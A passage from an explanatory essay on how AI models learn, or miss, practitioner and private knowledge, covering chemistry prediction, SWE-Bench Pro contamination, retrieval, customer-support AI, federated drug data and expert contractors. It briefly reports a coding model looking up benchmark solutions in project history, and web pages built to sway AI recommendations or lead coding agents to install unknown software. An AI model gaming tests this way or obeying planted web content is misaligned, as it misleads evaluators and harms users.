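Jia and colleagues then trained one set of prediction programs on the students' experiments and another on the random ones, using the same 37 amines for both. The best program in each set was a simple one that predicts an outcome from the most similar past experiments. The test used 110 new experiments with 11 amines that were in neither training set.

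| | Trained on the students' choices | Trained on random experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments in the training data | 467 | 370 |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| Share of the 41 successes it predicted | 46% | 85% |

Always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time, so the program trained on the students' choices had learned little that helped with new amines. The two programs disagreed about 23 experiments. The one trained on the students' choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded.

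The test favoured random training data, because the researchers had also chosen the test conditions at random. They therefore ran 100 more experiments that only one of the programs predicted would work. For two amines, each program predicted successes that the other did not, and the one trained on the students' choices did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12. For six others, only the program trained on random experiments made such predictions, and at least one worked for each amine. The students' records were a reasonable guide to what would work, but the program trained on them missed many other conditions that would also have worked.

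### What failed experiments add

The same group had already examined the value of failures, as its members recall in *Rolling the dice again*. For a 2016 paper in *Nature*, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues assembled data on nearly 4,000 experiments. According to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016), they had to transcribe the failed ones from unpublished notes.

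A program trained on these experiments recommended reactions with amines it had not seen. ChemistryViews reports that the program's recommendations succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. That result shows the whole method was useful, but not how much the failed experiments contributed, since a program and a chemist differ in many other ways. The conference abstract *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics* reports a more direct comparison, in which leaving out the failed experiments made the models overconfident.

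This is expected, because if the training data contains only successes, a program that always predicts success makes no mistakes in training, so training does not teach it what causes failure.

The 2016 and 2019 studies therefore found opposite errors. Programs trained without any failures predicted too many successes, while a program trained on a complete record of chemists' habits predicted too few. Training a model on a company's notebooks would correct the first error but could introduce the second. Pooling records between companies might help if their chemists have different habits.

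### Predicting what chemists use and predicting what works

A model trained on published recipes can learn which ones are popular without learning which are best. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) tested this on Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a reaction that uses palladium to join two molecules. The chemist has to choose a solvent and a base (a chemical that helps the reaction along). The researchers collected 16,748 examples from Reaxys, a curated database of published reactions, and grouped the solvents and bases into classes.

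They then asked models to predict which class the chemists had used for a given pair of molecules. For comparison, they scored a rule that always gives the most popular answer, whatever the molecules.

| What the model had to predict | Most popular answer | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| The base (7 classes) | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| The solvent (6 classes) | 29.8% | 51.7% |
| The solvent (13 classes) | 29.7% | 43.3% |
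| The base and the solvent together | 25.1% | 39.6% |
| Which of two recipes gave the higher yield | 43.7% | 51.3% |

Beker and colleagues conclude that the models did not do significantly better than the popularity rule. Their figures for solvents look better for the models, with the best one right about 52% of the time and the rule about 30%. But those figures measure how well a model predicts a chemist's choice, and a model could do that perfectly without being able to identify the best choice.

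The last row tests whether the models know which reaction conditions work better. The researchers found 316 cases in which chemists had joined the same two molecules under different conditions, with yields more than 10 percentage points apart. Asked to pick the conditions with the higher yield, the three models tested scored 35%, 47% and 51%, where guessing would score about 50%. The more popular conditions gave the higher yield in fewer than half of the cases, perhaps partly because chemists are more likely to test and report alternatives when the usual conditions disappoint.

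The researchers also trained models to predict the yield itself. Guessing the average yield of 77% for every reaction gave an average error of 16.3 percentage points, and the best model they designed had an error of 15.6. In real experiments, good and bad conditions typically produce yields 20 to 30 points apart, but the models predicted differences of only 5 to 10.

A model can learn little more from the published record. If nobody has reported using a solvent for some pair of molecules, the solvent may have failed or chemists may never have tried it. Reported yields are also high. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* examines another popular reaction and finds yields skewed upwards in both papers and patents, possibly because chemists improve a poor reaction before they report it. The database also omits some factors that affect yield, such as the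 chemist's skill.

The freely available data is also less reliable. Beker and colleagues checked 50 random entries from a public collection that a program had extracted from American patents, and found that as many as half might contain errors. They put the figure for Reaxys at about 10%.

The value of private data can be hard to judge. In *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022) trained models on the electronic notebooks of the drug company AstraZeneca. About 90% of the time, the models' top three suggestions included the chemicals that the company's chemists had used. That is impressive only if suggesting the most popular chemicals every time would do much worse. In Beker and colleagues' data, the three most popular classes of base covered 93.8% of reactions, so always suggesting those three would have scored higher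 than 90% on that task. Genheden and colleagues also found that their models need periodic retraining because chemists' choices change over time, so the notebooks evidently reflect fashions in chemistry as well as experimental results.

Beker and colleagues recommend having robots run the same reaction under many different conditions and record every result, good or bad. Franklin, Donaldson and colleagues analysed one such dataset, for a Suzuki–Miyaura reaction relevant to drug making, in *Extracting Mechanistic Information from an Open Data Set* (2026). They report that chemists are increasingly making this kind of data public.

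### Would a language model choose better?

The programs in these studies learned from tables of reactions. Yield-BERT, one of the models Beker and colleagues tested, is designed like a language model but reads a written notation for molecules instead of ordinary text. A current chatbot has also read explanations of why reactions work, and might use them to identify a better solvent. But it has read the same recipes, with the same preferences, and may recommend the usual solvent only because chemists usually mention it.

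Beker and colleagues' last test would help to show whether a chatbot has learned more than which recipes are popular. Researchers could give the chatbot two recipes for the same reaction and ask which has the higher yield, using a robot's results that were still unpublished when the chatbot's training data ended. They should include many pairs in which the less popular recipe had the higher yield, because a chatbot couldn't do well on those by relying on popularity alone.

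General tests of current models don't separate the two. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* lists GPT-6 Astra's 68.7% as the best score on DrugDiscoveryBench, which covers the computer work of early drug discovery. A model could pass many such tasks by following standard practice. The LabBench results on choosing experiments are more worrying for anyone who wants advice on what to try next.

### Internal documents in chip design

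Chip designers depend heavily on private material, including their company's earlier designs, bug reports and in-house software. In 2023 the chipmaker Nvidia described ChipNeMo, a set of models it had made by training Meta's Llama 2 further on its own design documents and code. In Nvidia's tests, the largest version beat GPT-4 at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for design software, and was competitive with it at summarising bug reports.

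GPT-4 was a much more capable general model, so the private material evidently made up for a large gap in general ability. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a specialised model can soon fall behind, as BloombergGPT did. Still, no amount of general ability would let a model work out the name of a command in a tool that only Nvidia uses.

Someone still has to supply that information, but further training is only one way to do it. To find out whether a specialised model is worth building now, a company could give a current general model the same documents through retrieval and compare the two models on the same work. If they did equally well, the benefit would come from the documents rather than the extra training.

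### Software: public code and private code

Programmers publish a great deal of code, and a computer can test it within seconds. Software should therefore be one of the easiest kinds of engineering for a model to learn, and benchmark scores support this.

SWE-bench and its successors are the standard benchmarks. A model receives all the files of a software project and a description of a bug or missing feature. It works as an agent, reading files and running commands over many turns, then submits a change. The change passes if it makes new tests succeed without breaking old ones.

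*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, contains 1,865 such tasks. The average solution changes 107 lines of code across four files. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, a held-out set has 858 from 12 others, and a private set has 276 from the private codebases of 18 startups. For the public and held-out sets, the researchers chose projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in commercial products, hoping that AI developers had left them out of their training data. A crawler can still copy code with such a licence, so the private set is less likely to have been used in training.

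The table compares scores on the public and private sets. The private scores for 2026 come from Morph, which sells AI coding services and copied the scores from Scale's leaderboard in September.

| Model | Public code | Private code | Fall, as a share of the public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 48% |
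| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 25% |
| **2026** | | | |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 27% |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 9% |

Every model scored lower on private code than on public code, although the private set is so small that chance could explain the drop for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer models' scores fell by a smaller percentage than those of the 2025 models. The newer models also solved far more private tasks, so at least some of what they learned applies beyond public projects.

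Comparisons between public and private scores can mislead when the tests were run under different limits. On Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on public code, 34 percentage points above its private score, but most models on that leaderboard had up to 250 turns and no spending limit. With at most 50 turns and $2 per task, which seems closer to the conditions of the early private tests, Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on public code. Most of the 34-point gap therefore came from the looser limits on the public test.

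### Are the private tasks simply harder?

The startups' tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to privacy. Deng and colleagues found that every model failed more than 90% of the tasks from some public projects, while some models solved over half of the tasks from others. With so much variation, average solve rates for a group of 11 projects and a group of 18 could easily differ by 10 points even if models had never read any of them.

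The held-out set uses public code, as the public set does, but its tasks are unpublished. If models scored about the same on these two sets and lower on the startups' code, having read the published tasks would be unlikely to explain the gap. Scale does not plan to publish results for the held-out set on its leaderboards.

A better method is to keep the task the same and change only how familiar it looks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, using SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 tasks from well-known public projects. They disguised each project in four ways:

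- They reworded the description of the problem.
- They renamed files, functions and other parts of the project, so that "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite" everywhere.
- They changed the order of the definitions within each file.
- They rewrote the code near the bug so that it did the same thing in a different way.

For the last two changes, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the code worked as before and still contained the bug. Human reviewers also checked a sample of tasks for each of the four changes.

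Disguising the project with all four changes lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming lowered scores the most. The models also took more steps, and they used over 80% of the extra steps to find their way around the project.

A disguise might simply make the code harder to read, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on tasks created after the models' release. On those tasks, the disguise increased the amount of work but did not lower the share of tasks solved. This is good evidence that part of the models' success on the older tasks came from having read the projects or their fixes in training. But the newer tasks may come from less famous projects, so the comparison can't separate memory of a particular fix from general familiarity with a project.

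The researchers also tested directly whether the models had memorized the tasks. They gave each model a task's identifier and a small part of its description, then revealed more of the description in stages. Experts checked the responses for correct details that the prompt did not contain. Every model supplied such details for more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%. Some of the vaguer matches could be good guesses, because a bug's description often suggests which file contains the bug.

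Disguising the tasks lowers scores by about as much as moving from public to private code does on SWE-Bench Pro. Memorization could therefore account for the whole drop on SWE-Bench Pro, but the two experiments used different tasks and models, and SWE-bench Verified had been public for longer. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of contamination.

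A model's memory of public code is useful outside tests too. It helps programmers who use a popular open-source library, but they would be wrong to expect the same level of help with a company's private codebase.

### Tests that depend on unstated details

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing its public set. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests are so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. More often, the tests require something that the task description omits or even contradicts. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable and reports that some tests require the exact class names the original programmers chose. Its author argues that a model can pass those tests only by guessing what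 the maintainers had in mind or remembering their code.

These faults make high scores suspicious. OpenAI's human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, and considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The remaining broken tasks, about 25% of the total, have faults that mostly make them harder to pass. If honest work could never pass any of those, the highest honest score would be about 75%. The best public score was already 80.3% at the time of the audit, and Morph lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, as measured by the model's developer. Models with these scores must have passed some of the faulty tasks, by guessing the conventional name, remembering the original code or finding the answer somewhere.

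Many of the test environments included the project's history, which contained the correct solution, and in some cases the models found it there. Morph describes a user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 21 of 100 tasks, before the makers of the agent software fixed the problem in March 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding the same behaviour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. If the private tasks' environments also included the projects' histories, looking up solutions could have raised scores on both sets.

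Scale has since released a second version of the public set, with 642 tasks it has checked. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them, and 98.0% of a harder selection. The leading models now have almost no room left to improve on this test of well-specified changes to public code. The private scores above are from older models, and Scale's overview lists no private counterpart to the new version.

### What a codebase does not contain

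Private code is less hidden from the agent in these tests than a private process setting would be, because the agent can read the whole codebase. A model that has never seen the startup's code can still look up how it handles payments, as a new employee would. If missing knowledge causes part of the drop in performance, it is mostly knowledge that isn't in the files, such as why the team rejected an obvious design or what a customer expects.

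Deng and colleagues measured something close to this. Most tasks began as brief notes between colleagues, so human experts wrote a list of requirements for each one and, where necessary, specified names for new parts of the program. One task is to make a book catalogue use Google Books as an extra source of information. The experts' requirements include the web address for storing the results and a rule that if a search returns more than one book, the program should log a warning and skip it. A member of the team might know these things or ask a colleague, but an outsider couldn't reliably work them out.

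Without these additions, GPT-5's score on the public set fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. GPT-5 lost 17.5 percentage points this way, compared with 10.2 when it was tested on private code instead of public code. Some of the models' solutions may have worked but been marked as failures only because they used a different name, so part of the 17.5-point loss is unfair. But a real team would also reject such a solution if other parts of its software relied on the name.

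Newer models may infer more of these details from the surrounding code, but the code doesn't reflect some decisions, so the agent needs to ask about them. Scale's HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice missing information and ask a suitable question. Muse Wonder 1.0 has the highest score, 79.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%.

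## Supplying the missing knowledge

The best way to fill a gap depends on why the knowledge is missing. The table compares the main options.

| Method | Gap it fits best | Main cost | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Proprietary knowledge that is written down | Organising and licensing documents | The answer isn't in the documents, or the model misjudges what it finds |
| Training on private records | Skills that show in thousands of examples of the work | Collecting records with known outcomes | The model copies habits, or has too few examples of a problem |
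| Pooling data between companies | Questions on which no single company has enough data | Agreeing on standards and sharing the benefits | Companies with the best data gain least |
| Paid experts and practice tasks | Judgment that experts can explain, or can recognise in an answer | Experts' time | Experts can't or mustn't share what matters most |
| Inference from experts' behaviour | Know-how that experts use but don't explain | Recording what experts do | The decisions leave no record |
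| Users' conversations | Everyday problems that nobody publishes | Protecting privacy | Nobody records how the problem turned out |

### Giving a model documents to read

A typical retrieval system splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. Because the model doesn't change, a company can replace an outdated document immediately and switch to a better model without repeating any training.

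For a question that somebody in the organisation could answer, the chance that retrieval supplies the answer is roughly

P(someone recorded it) × P(the search finds it) × P(the model uses it correctly)

where each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. If these are 70%, 80% and 90%, the result is about 50%. A perfect search would raise it to 63%, but no improvement in the software could raise it above 70%, because the rest of the knowledge is not in the documents.

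The search can fail because practitioners don't write the way other people ask questions. Someone looking for patients with no fever and a normal pulse may miss every note that says only "AVSS".

A model may also find the right document and still answer as it would have without it. The models that Lee and colleagues tested were much less likely to reverse an investment decision when a few arguments still supported it, and company archives tend to contain such mixed evidence. But ChatGPT did lower its forecasts when Cao and colleagues supplied the missing Chinese news. A company can test its own system by asking about cases where its documents contradict the textbooks, such as a machine that it runs below the usual pressure because of an old fault.

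Permission to retrieve a text is becoming separate from permission to train on it. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes an academic publisher that allows retrieval of some of its books but withholds training rights. Specialist publishers may find this more acceptable than licensing books for training, because they can stop supplying a book later. A service in limited testing can also quote a price to a program that tries to read a web page.

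Another weakness of retrieval from the open web is that anyone can publish a page in the hope that a model will read it. Lorica reports that some sites have produced hundreds of thousands of pages designed to influence AI recommendations. Documentation on more than 100 websites led coding agents to install software whose owner nobody could identify. A private archive is safer, but it may still contain emails and attachments from outsiders.

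### Learning from a company's conversations

Training on private records can teach a model things that none of the records state. The best evidence comes from a study of customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which covered 5,172 agents at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States by text chat. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

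The AI tool was a version of GPT-3 trained further on the company's past chats. Each chat had a label showing whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and the developers gave extra weight to chats by the best agents. While an agent chatted with a customer, the tool suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. The agent could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

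The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two people to train the agents. This allowed the researchers to compare agents who had the tool with others who did not have it yet. They fitted the equation

problems solved per hour = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of experience + β × AI + noise

where AI is 1 if the agent had the tool that month and 0 if not. Including each agent's usual level matters because the agents who received the tool were already faster. Without it, the estimated gain was 24%. With it, β was 0.30 problems per hour, a gain of 15% on the earlier average of 1.97.

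Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, with an increase of 30%. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little. Customer satisfaction did not change noticeably overall.

These results fit the idea that the transcripts contained unstated know-how. For example, good agents ask more questions before they offer a solution, and a model can learn when to do this from thousands of chats even if nobody has written a rule. After the tool was introduced, weaker agents' messages became more like those of stronger agents. Agents also kept some of their improvement during software outages, when they couldn't use the tool, so they had evidently learned something from it.

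But the tool also linked to technical documents and helped agents write fluent English, and the study can't separate these benefits from know-how passed on by the best agents. Managers also chose who received the tool first. A small randomised pilot gave similar results, although the researchers had no record of who was in its control group, so they compared the treated agents with everyone else.

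Customer support suits this method unusually well because the chat is the work itself, as a contract is for a lawyer, and the company soon knows whether the agent solved the problem. A hospital note only briefly describes the work, and the result of a treatment may appear months later in another hospital's records. Training on notes taught MeLLaMA their shorthand, which falls short of teaching it how the best doctors make decisions.

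The tool gave no suggestions on topics where it had too few examples, so it could not help with problems that were new to everyone. It helped most with moderately rare problems, which an individual agent seldom sees but the company as a whole has seen often enough for the tool to learn from.

Experts may gain little from a model trained on people like them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, tested AI help for agents who handle many short, simultaneous chats about online purchases. Its evidence suggests that the AI can also disrupt the way top performers work.

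A specialised model needs retraining as the company's products change, and a better general model may outperform it, as happened to BloombergGPT. Retrieval therefore costs less when the documents state the answer, which was probably true of much of the material used to train Nvidia's ChipNeMo. Training makes more sense when the useful pattern is spread over many records and no single record explains it.

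### Drug companies that share what their data teach

Some questions need more data than any one company has. Drug companies want to predict whether a molecule will be toxic or how quickly the body will remove it, but each has tested only part of the range of possible molecules. They also treat their results as valuable property. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* notes that they are often unwilling to share even failed compounds.

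Federated learning lets companies train a model together without showing each other their data. Each company runs a copy of the model on its own results, calculates how the parameters should change to reduce the errors, and sends only these changes to a shared platform. In MELLODDY, a project of ten drug companies that ran from 2019 to 2022, the platform combined all the partners' changes to update a common model, as *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* explains. Repeating this many times trains the model on data that no outsider has seen.

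The project's own paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports that the partners' data covered more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion measurements. Every company's predictions improved, with markedly larger gains on safety tests and on how the body processes a drug. Adding more data kept helping, but by less and less.

The average gains were small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives them as 4% for predicting categories, such as active or inactive, and 2% for predicting quantities. These percentages are shares of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

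gain = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The companies' own models had already scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on categories, where 1 is perfect. A gain of 4% would raise a score of 0.70 to only about 0.71. Coverage improved more, by a median of 12%, which roughly means the models could make confident predictions about more molecules. That may matter more to a chemist working with an unfamiliar type of compound.

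The benefits were also uneven. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, recalls that companies contributing a lot of data got little back, while those contributing a little got more. A company with an excellent archive therefore has the least reason to join, and the pool would be less useful to everyone else without it.

Newer projects try to avoid this by choosing their partners. Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its prediction models through its TuneLab platform, and in return those companies help train the models on their own data. Amsen reports that more than 600 companies applied and about 50 had been accepted by April 2026. Five companies are testing a similar scheme for antibodies and other biological drugs, where differences between laboratories' methods make results hard to combine.

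Pooling data cannot supply results that no partner has. Most drug-discovery data concern molecules related to well-known diseases, and Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca told Amsen that this lack of variety is the bottleneck. He suggests companies might do better to produce new data together and publish it. One such project, OpenBind, aims to work out half a million structures of proteins attached to small molecules. Jia and colleagues' random crystal experiments showed that deliberately varied data can help.

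All these models predict the properties of molecules. The same method could train a language model on several hospitals' notes or several banks' loan files, but we can't tell from MELLODDY's gains how much that would help.

### Paying experts to write problems and grade answers

AI developers also buy practitioner knowledge from individuals. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that the company Mercor has placed tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts, including doctors, lawyers and social workers, to create training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Pay can be high, as the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) indicates, but many contractors earn far less.

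An expert typically writes a realistic request, an ideal answer, and a checklist for grading other answers. Developers often want requests that current models get wrong, so the expert may have to try several before finding one. Other experts then review the material. Some contractors also correct a model's answers or write out the steps they took to reach their own answers.

The checklist turns a task without a single right answer into something a model can practise. Suppose a banker asks whether to lend to a restaurant chain. The checklist might give three points for noticing that the main lease ends before the loan does, two for calculating correctly whether profits cover the interest, and one for a clear recommendation. The model's reward is

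reward = points earned / points available

An answer that misses the lease but does everything else scores 3 out of 6. The model produces many answers to the same request, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Writing a checklist can bring out knowledge that an interview would miss. The banker might never think to tell a trainee to compare the lease with the loan, but would notice at once if an answer left out the comparison. Checklists work well for what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge and mismatched salience. They don't work for skills that depend on touch, because a surgeon can't put the feel of tissue into writing. A model trained with a checklist may also learn only to satisfy it. If no item covers the chain's dependence on one famous chef, training doesn't reward the model for raising it.

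The grades also reflect the expert's beliefs. A doctor who learned about a drug from the same journals as the model may reward an answer that repeats the journals' exaggerated results. A bank could avoid this problem by grading old loan decisions against what the borrowers later repaid.

Much of what an expert knows belongs to an employer. People can usually take their general skills to a new job, but not confidential files or trade secrets. To get around this, teams of bankers, consultants or lawyers can act as colleagues at a fictional company, write its emails, slides and forecasts, and then set tasks that depend on them. This reveals nobody's secrets, but it omits problems that the teams didn't think of and a real archive would contain, such as a supplier failing for an unexpected reason.

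Another way is to ask for real files. OpenAI and the training-data company Handshake AI have reportedly asked contractors to upload work from past and current jobs. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, contractors supply the finished file and the request that led to it, and OpenAI gives them a tool to help remove private and proprietary information. The original request is useful because it shows how much a colleague leaves unsaid.

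Storyboard18 reports that legal experts see a significant risk in relying on contractors to recognise what is confidential. A careless contractor could expose an employer's secrets. If contractors are careful, they will delete the prices, the supplier's name and the reason for rejecting an offer, which may be the details that made the file valuable. Confidentiality rules therefore probably keep out much of the most valuable proprietary knowledge, though nobody appears to have measured how much.

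The people who accept this work are not a random sample of their professions either. Futurism describes a car journalist laid off in 2024 and a video editor who both train models for Mercor, and Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes a reporter who has worked for Meta. Losing a job is weak evidence about someone's ability, especially in a shrinking industry. But people with full schedules and well-paid positions have less reason to take part, and a trader with a profitable method can earn more by using it than by explaining it. Some contractors under time pressure have also broken the rules by using chatbots to help write their tasks, so some of the knowledge that developers pay experts for may come from another model.

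### Working out what experts do from their decisions

If experts can't explain what they do, a model might work it out by comparing their decisions with other people's. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested this on an existing collection of conversations from online mathematics lessons for children aged about six to eleven. Each conversation ends with a pupil's mistake and comes with a novice tutor's original reply and a better reply from an expert.

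The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. For comparison, they used a three-step method that earlier researchers had drawn up by interviewing four expert tutors. They also had GPT-4o write steps without seeing any conversations and, separately, write exactly three steps after seeing them.

In the main experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics replied to pupils' mistakes. Most of these novices had first read one of these guides. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and how caring they were. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts' score on the same mistakes.

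| Guide given to the novices | Points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without conversations | 0.48 |
| Three steps from GPT-4o, written with conversations | 0.46 |
| The experts' own method | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written with conversations and no limit on number | −0.09 |

Novices with the last guide scored about the same as the experts and significantly better than novices with any other guide. Restricting GPT-4o to three steps removed the advantage.

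The improvement over the experts' method was mainly in tone. Novices with GPT-4o's best guide wrote replies that were much more caring but not significantly more useful. One of the guide's eight steps was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies opened with a phrase such as "Good try". The experts' method included encouragement only as one of many options.

Telling tutors to be encouraging hardly requires tacit knowledge. In a separate test in which GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, the researchers replaced its guide with general tips from university and college teaching pages. The tips scored about as well overall, although the guide based on conversations produced more useful replies. When GPT-4o could retrieve from all 420 available conversations, its guide also scored better than the tips overall.

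GPT-4o seems to have extracted about as much useful teaching method from examples as interviewers had obtained from experts, and to have expressed the friendly part more clearly. That could save an organisation many interviews. The study didn't test any pupils, so it doesn't show that they learned more. Overall, scores from eight experienced tutors agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.71), but they agreed less well on usefulness (0.54).

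How well the method works also depends on the number of examples and the model. Guides based on only one to three conversations were unreliable. The older Claude 3 Haiku gained nothing from the guides it wrote, while newer Claude models gave results similar to GPT-4o's.

In text tutoring, as in customer support, the record captures nearly everything the expert did. An organisation could try the same method on an underwriter's decisions or a buyer's choice of suppliers if it kept the evidence available when each decision was made. But a model that explains why experts act as they do may only be explaining a habit. For example, given the notebooks of the chemists who nearly always worked at pH 8, it could write a clear guide recommending pH 8.

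### What people tell chatbots

Professionals now type a lot of unpublished knowledge into chatbots. An engineer who tells a model that the seal it suggested will fail in hot oil has written down something that might otherwise have gone unrecorded. Developers can use such conversations to find out what people need and where models go wrong.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible answers. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. OpenAI's contractors see whole conversations, including any professional details in them. But the instructions Cox describes are mostly about helpfulness, accuracy and tone, so they are not evidence that OpenAI is collecting trade secrets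 from its users.

Most users probably don't expect this. Cox found prompts in which people asked ChatGPT not to share what they had written. Reviewers don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI runs conversations through a program that removes personal information, but acknowledges that the program can miss unusual identifiers.

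A user's consent may also not be enough, because a doctor who asks about a patient, or a lawyer who pastes in a client's contract, is sharing someone else's information. Even without a name, a rare disease and a small town may identify the patient. Removing both would protect the patient but make the case less informative. Hospitals face the same trade-off when they delete exact dates.

Practitioner knowledge taken from conversations is also hard to verify. The model's developer usually can't tell whether the engineer was right about the seal, because the conversation ends before anyone fits it. Conversations also have their own reporting bias, because people ask about what puzzles them and have no reason to mention what they do correctly every day.

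### A smaller gap or a different sample?

Optimists can point out that these methods supply several kinds of missing knowledge. Retrieval provides proprietary facts, transcripts pass on some of the best agents' habits, and a checklist can capture a judgment that its author had never put into words. The Chinese news measurably improved forecasts, and the support agents' chats measurably improved performance at work. As developers and companies add more sources, a model should rely less on what people chose to publish.

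Sceptics can reply that each source is selective too. Companies with the best data gain least by pooling it, busy experts decline contracts, and careful contractors delete revealing details. More private data may not correct a skew in public text. Suppose companies add private records from another 1,000 attempts to the 600 published reports in the first section's invented example, where half of all attempts succeed.

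| Records supplied privately | Successes in the combined data | Failures in the combined data | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 150 | 75% |
| 60% of successes and 20% of failures | 750 | 250 | 75% |
| 60% of successes and 60% of failures | 750 | 450 | 62.5% |

Both sets of private records add hundreds of cases, but only the set that treats successes and failures equally brings the estimated success rate closer to the truth. Even then, the published reports keep the estimate too high. Calculating the rate from that set alone would be more accurate.

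The sceptics' objection matters most for base rates and other general conclusions, and much less for a company's questions about its own affairs. A plant's repair log is a poor sample of the world's pumps, but it is the right source for a question about one of that plant's pumps. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* similarly expects private drug data to be of the highest quality but limited to what interests the company.

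Models may also reduce the supply of new expertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best support agents followed the tool's suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. If those agents write fewer original replies, the next version of the tool will have less to learn from when a new problem appears. A company could reduce this risk by marking which replies its agents wrote unaided and by having its best agents handle unfamiliar problems without suggestions.

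## Deciding how far to trust a model's judgment on a given question

The same model can give excellent advice on treating high potassium and poor advice on choosing a supplier, so anyone using it to make a decision has to judge the question as well as the model. Deciding what kind of question it is takes a few minutes. If the decision is important enough, the next step is to test the model on past cases.

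### Sorting the question

Five things affect how much a model is likely to have learned about a question:

1. Is the answer public? If it is in a guideline or a manual, the model has probably read it, and a person can look it up.
2. Who had a reason to write about it? Companies that sell a product usually write more about it than customers who gave up on it.
3. Did anyone record the failures?
4. Does the answer's value depend on secrecy, as a trading method's does?
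5. Can someone check the answer quickly?

The table applies these to four questions that people might ask a model.

| Question | Public answer? | Who writes about it? | Failures recorded? | Depends on secrecy? | Quick to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the standard treatment for dangerously high potassium? | Yes | Doctors | Partly | No | Yes, in a guideline |
| Why does this test fail in our software? | No | Our programmers | Yes, in our bug reports | No | Yes, by running the test |
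| Will our new stock-control system be working within a year? | Partly | Mostly firms that sell such systems | Rarely in public | No | No |
| Which small company's shares will do best next year? | No | Often people who own the shares | Rarely | Yes | No |

A quick check can make up for bad answers to the other four questions. The model has never seen the company's software, but it can read the files and try a repair, and a wrong attempt does little harm. The check has to cover what matters, though, since some of the faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro let incomplete repairs pass.

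The question about shares is the worst one to ask, because a model is unlikely to have read anything valuable that other investors haven't. It is harder to decide how far to trust the model on the stock-control question. The model has read about many such projects, but mostly in accounts written by the sellers, and the company won't know for a year whether the answer was right. The model is worth testing on a question like that.

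### Testing a model on closed cases

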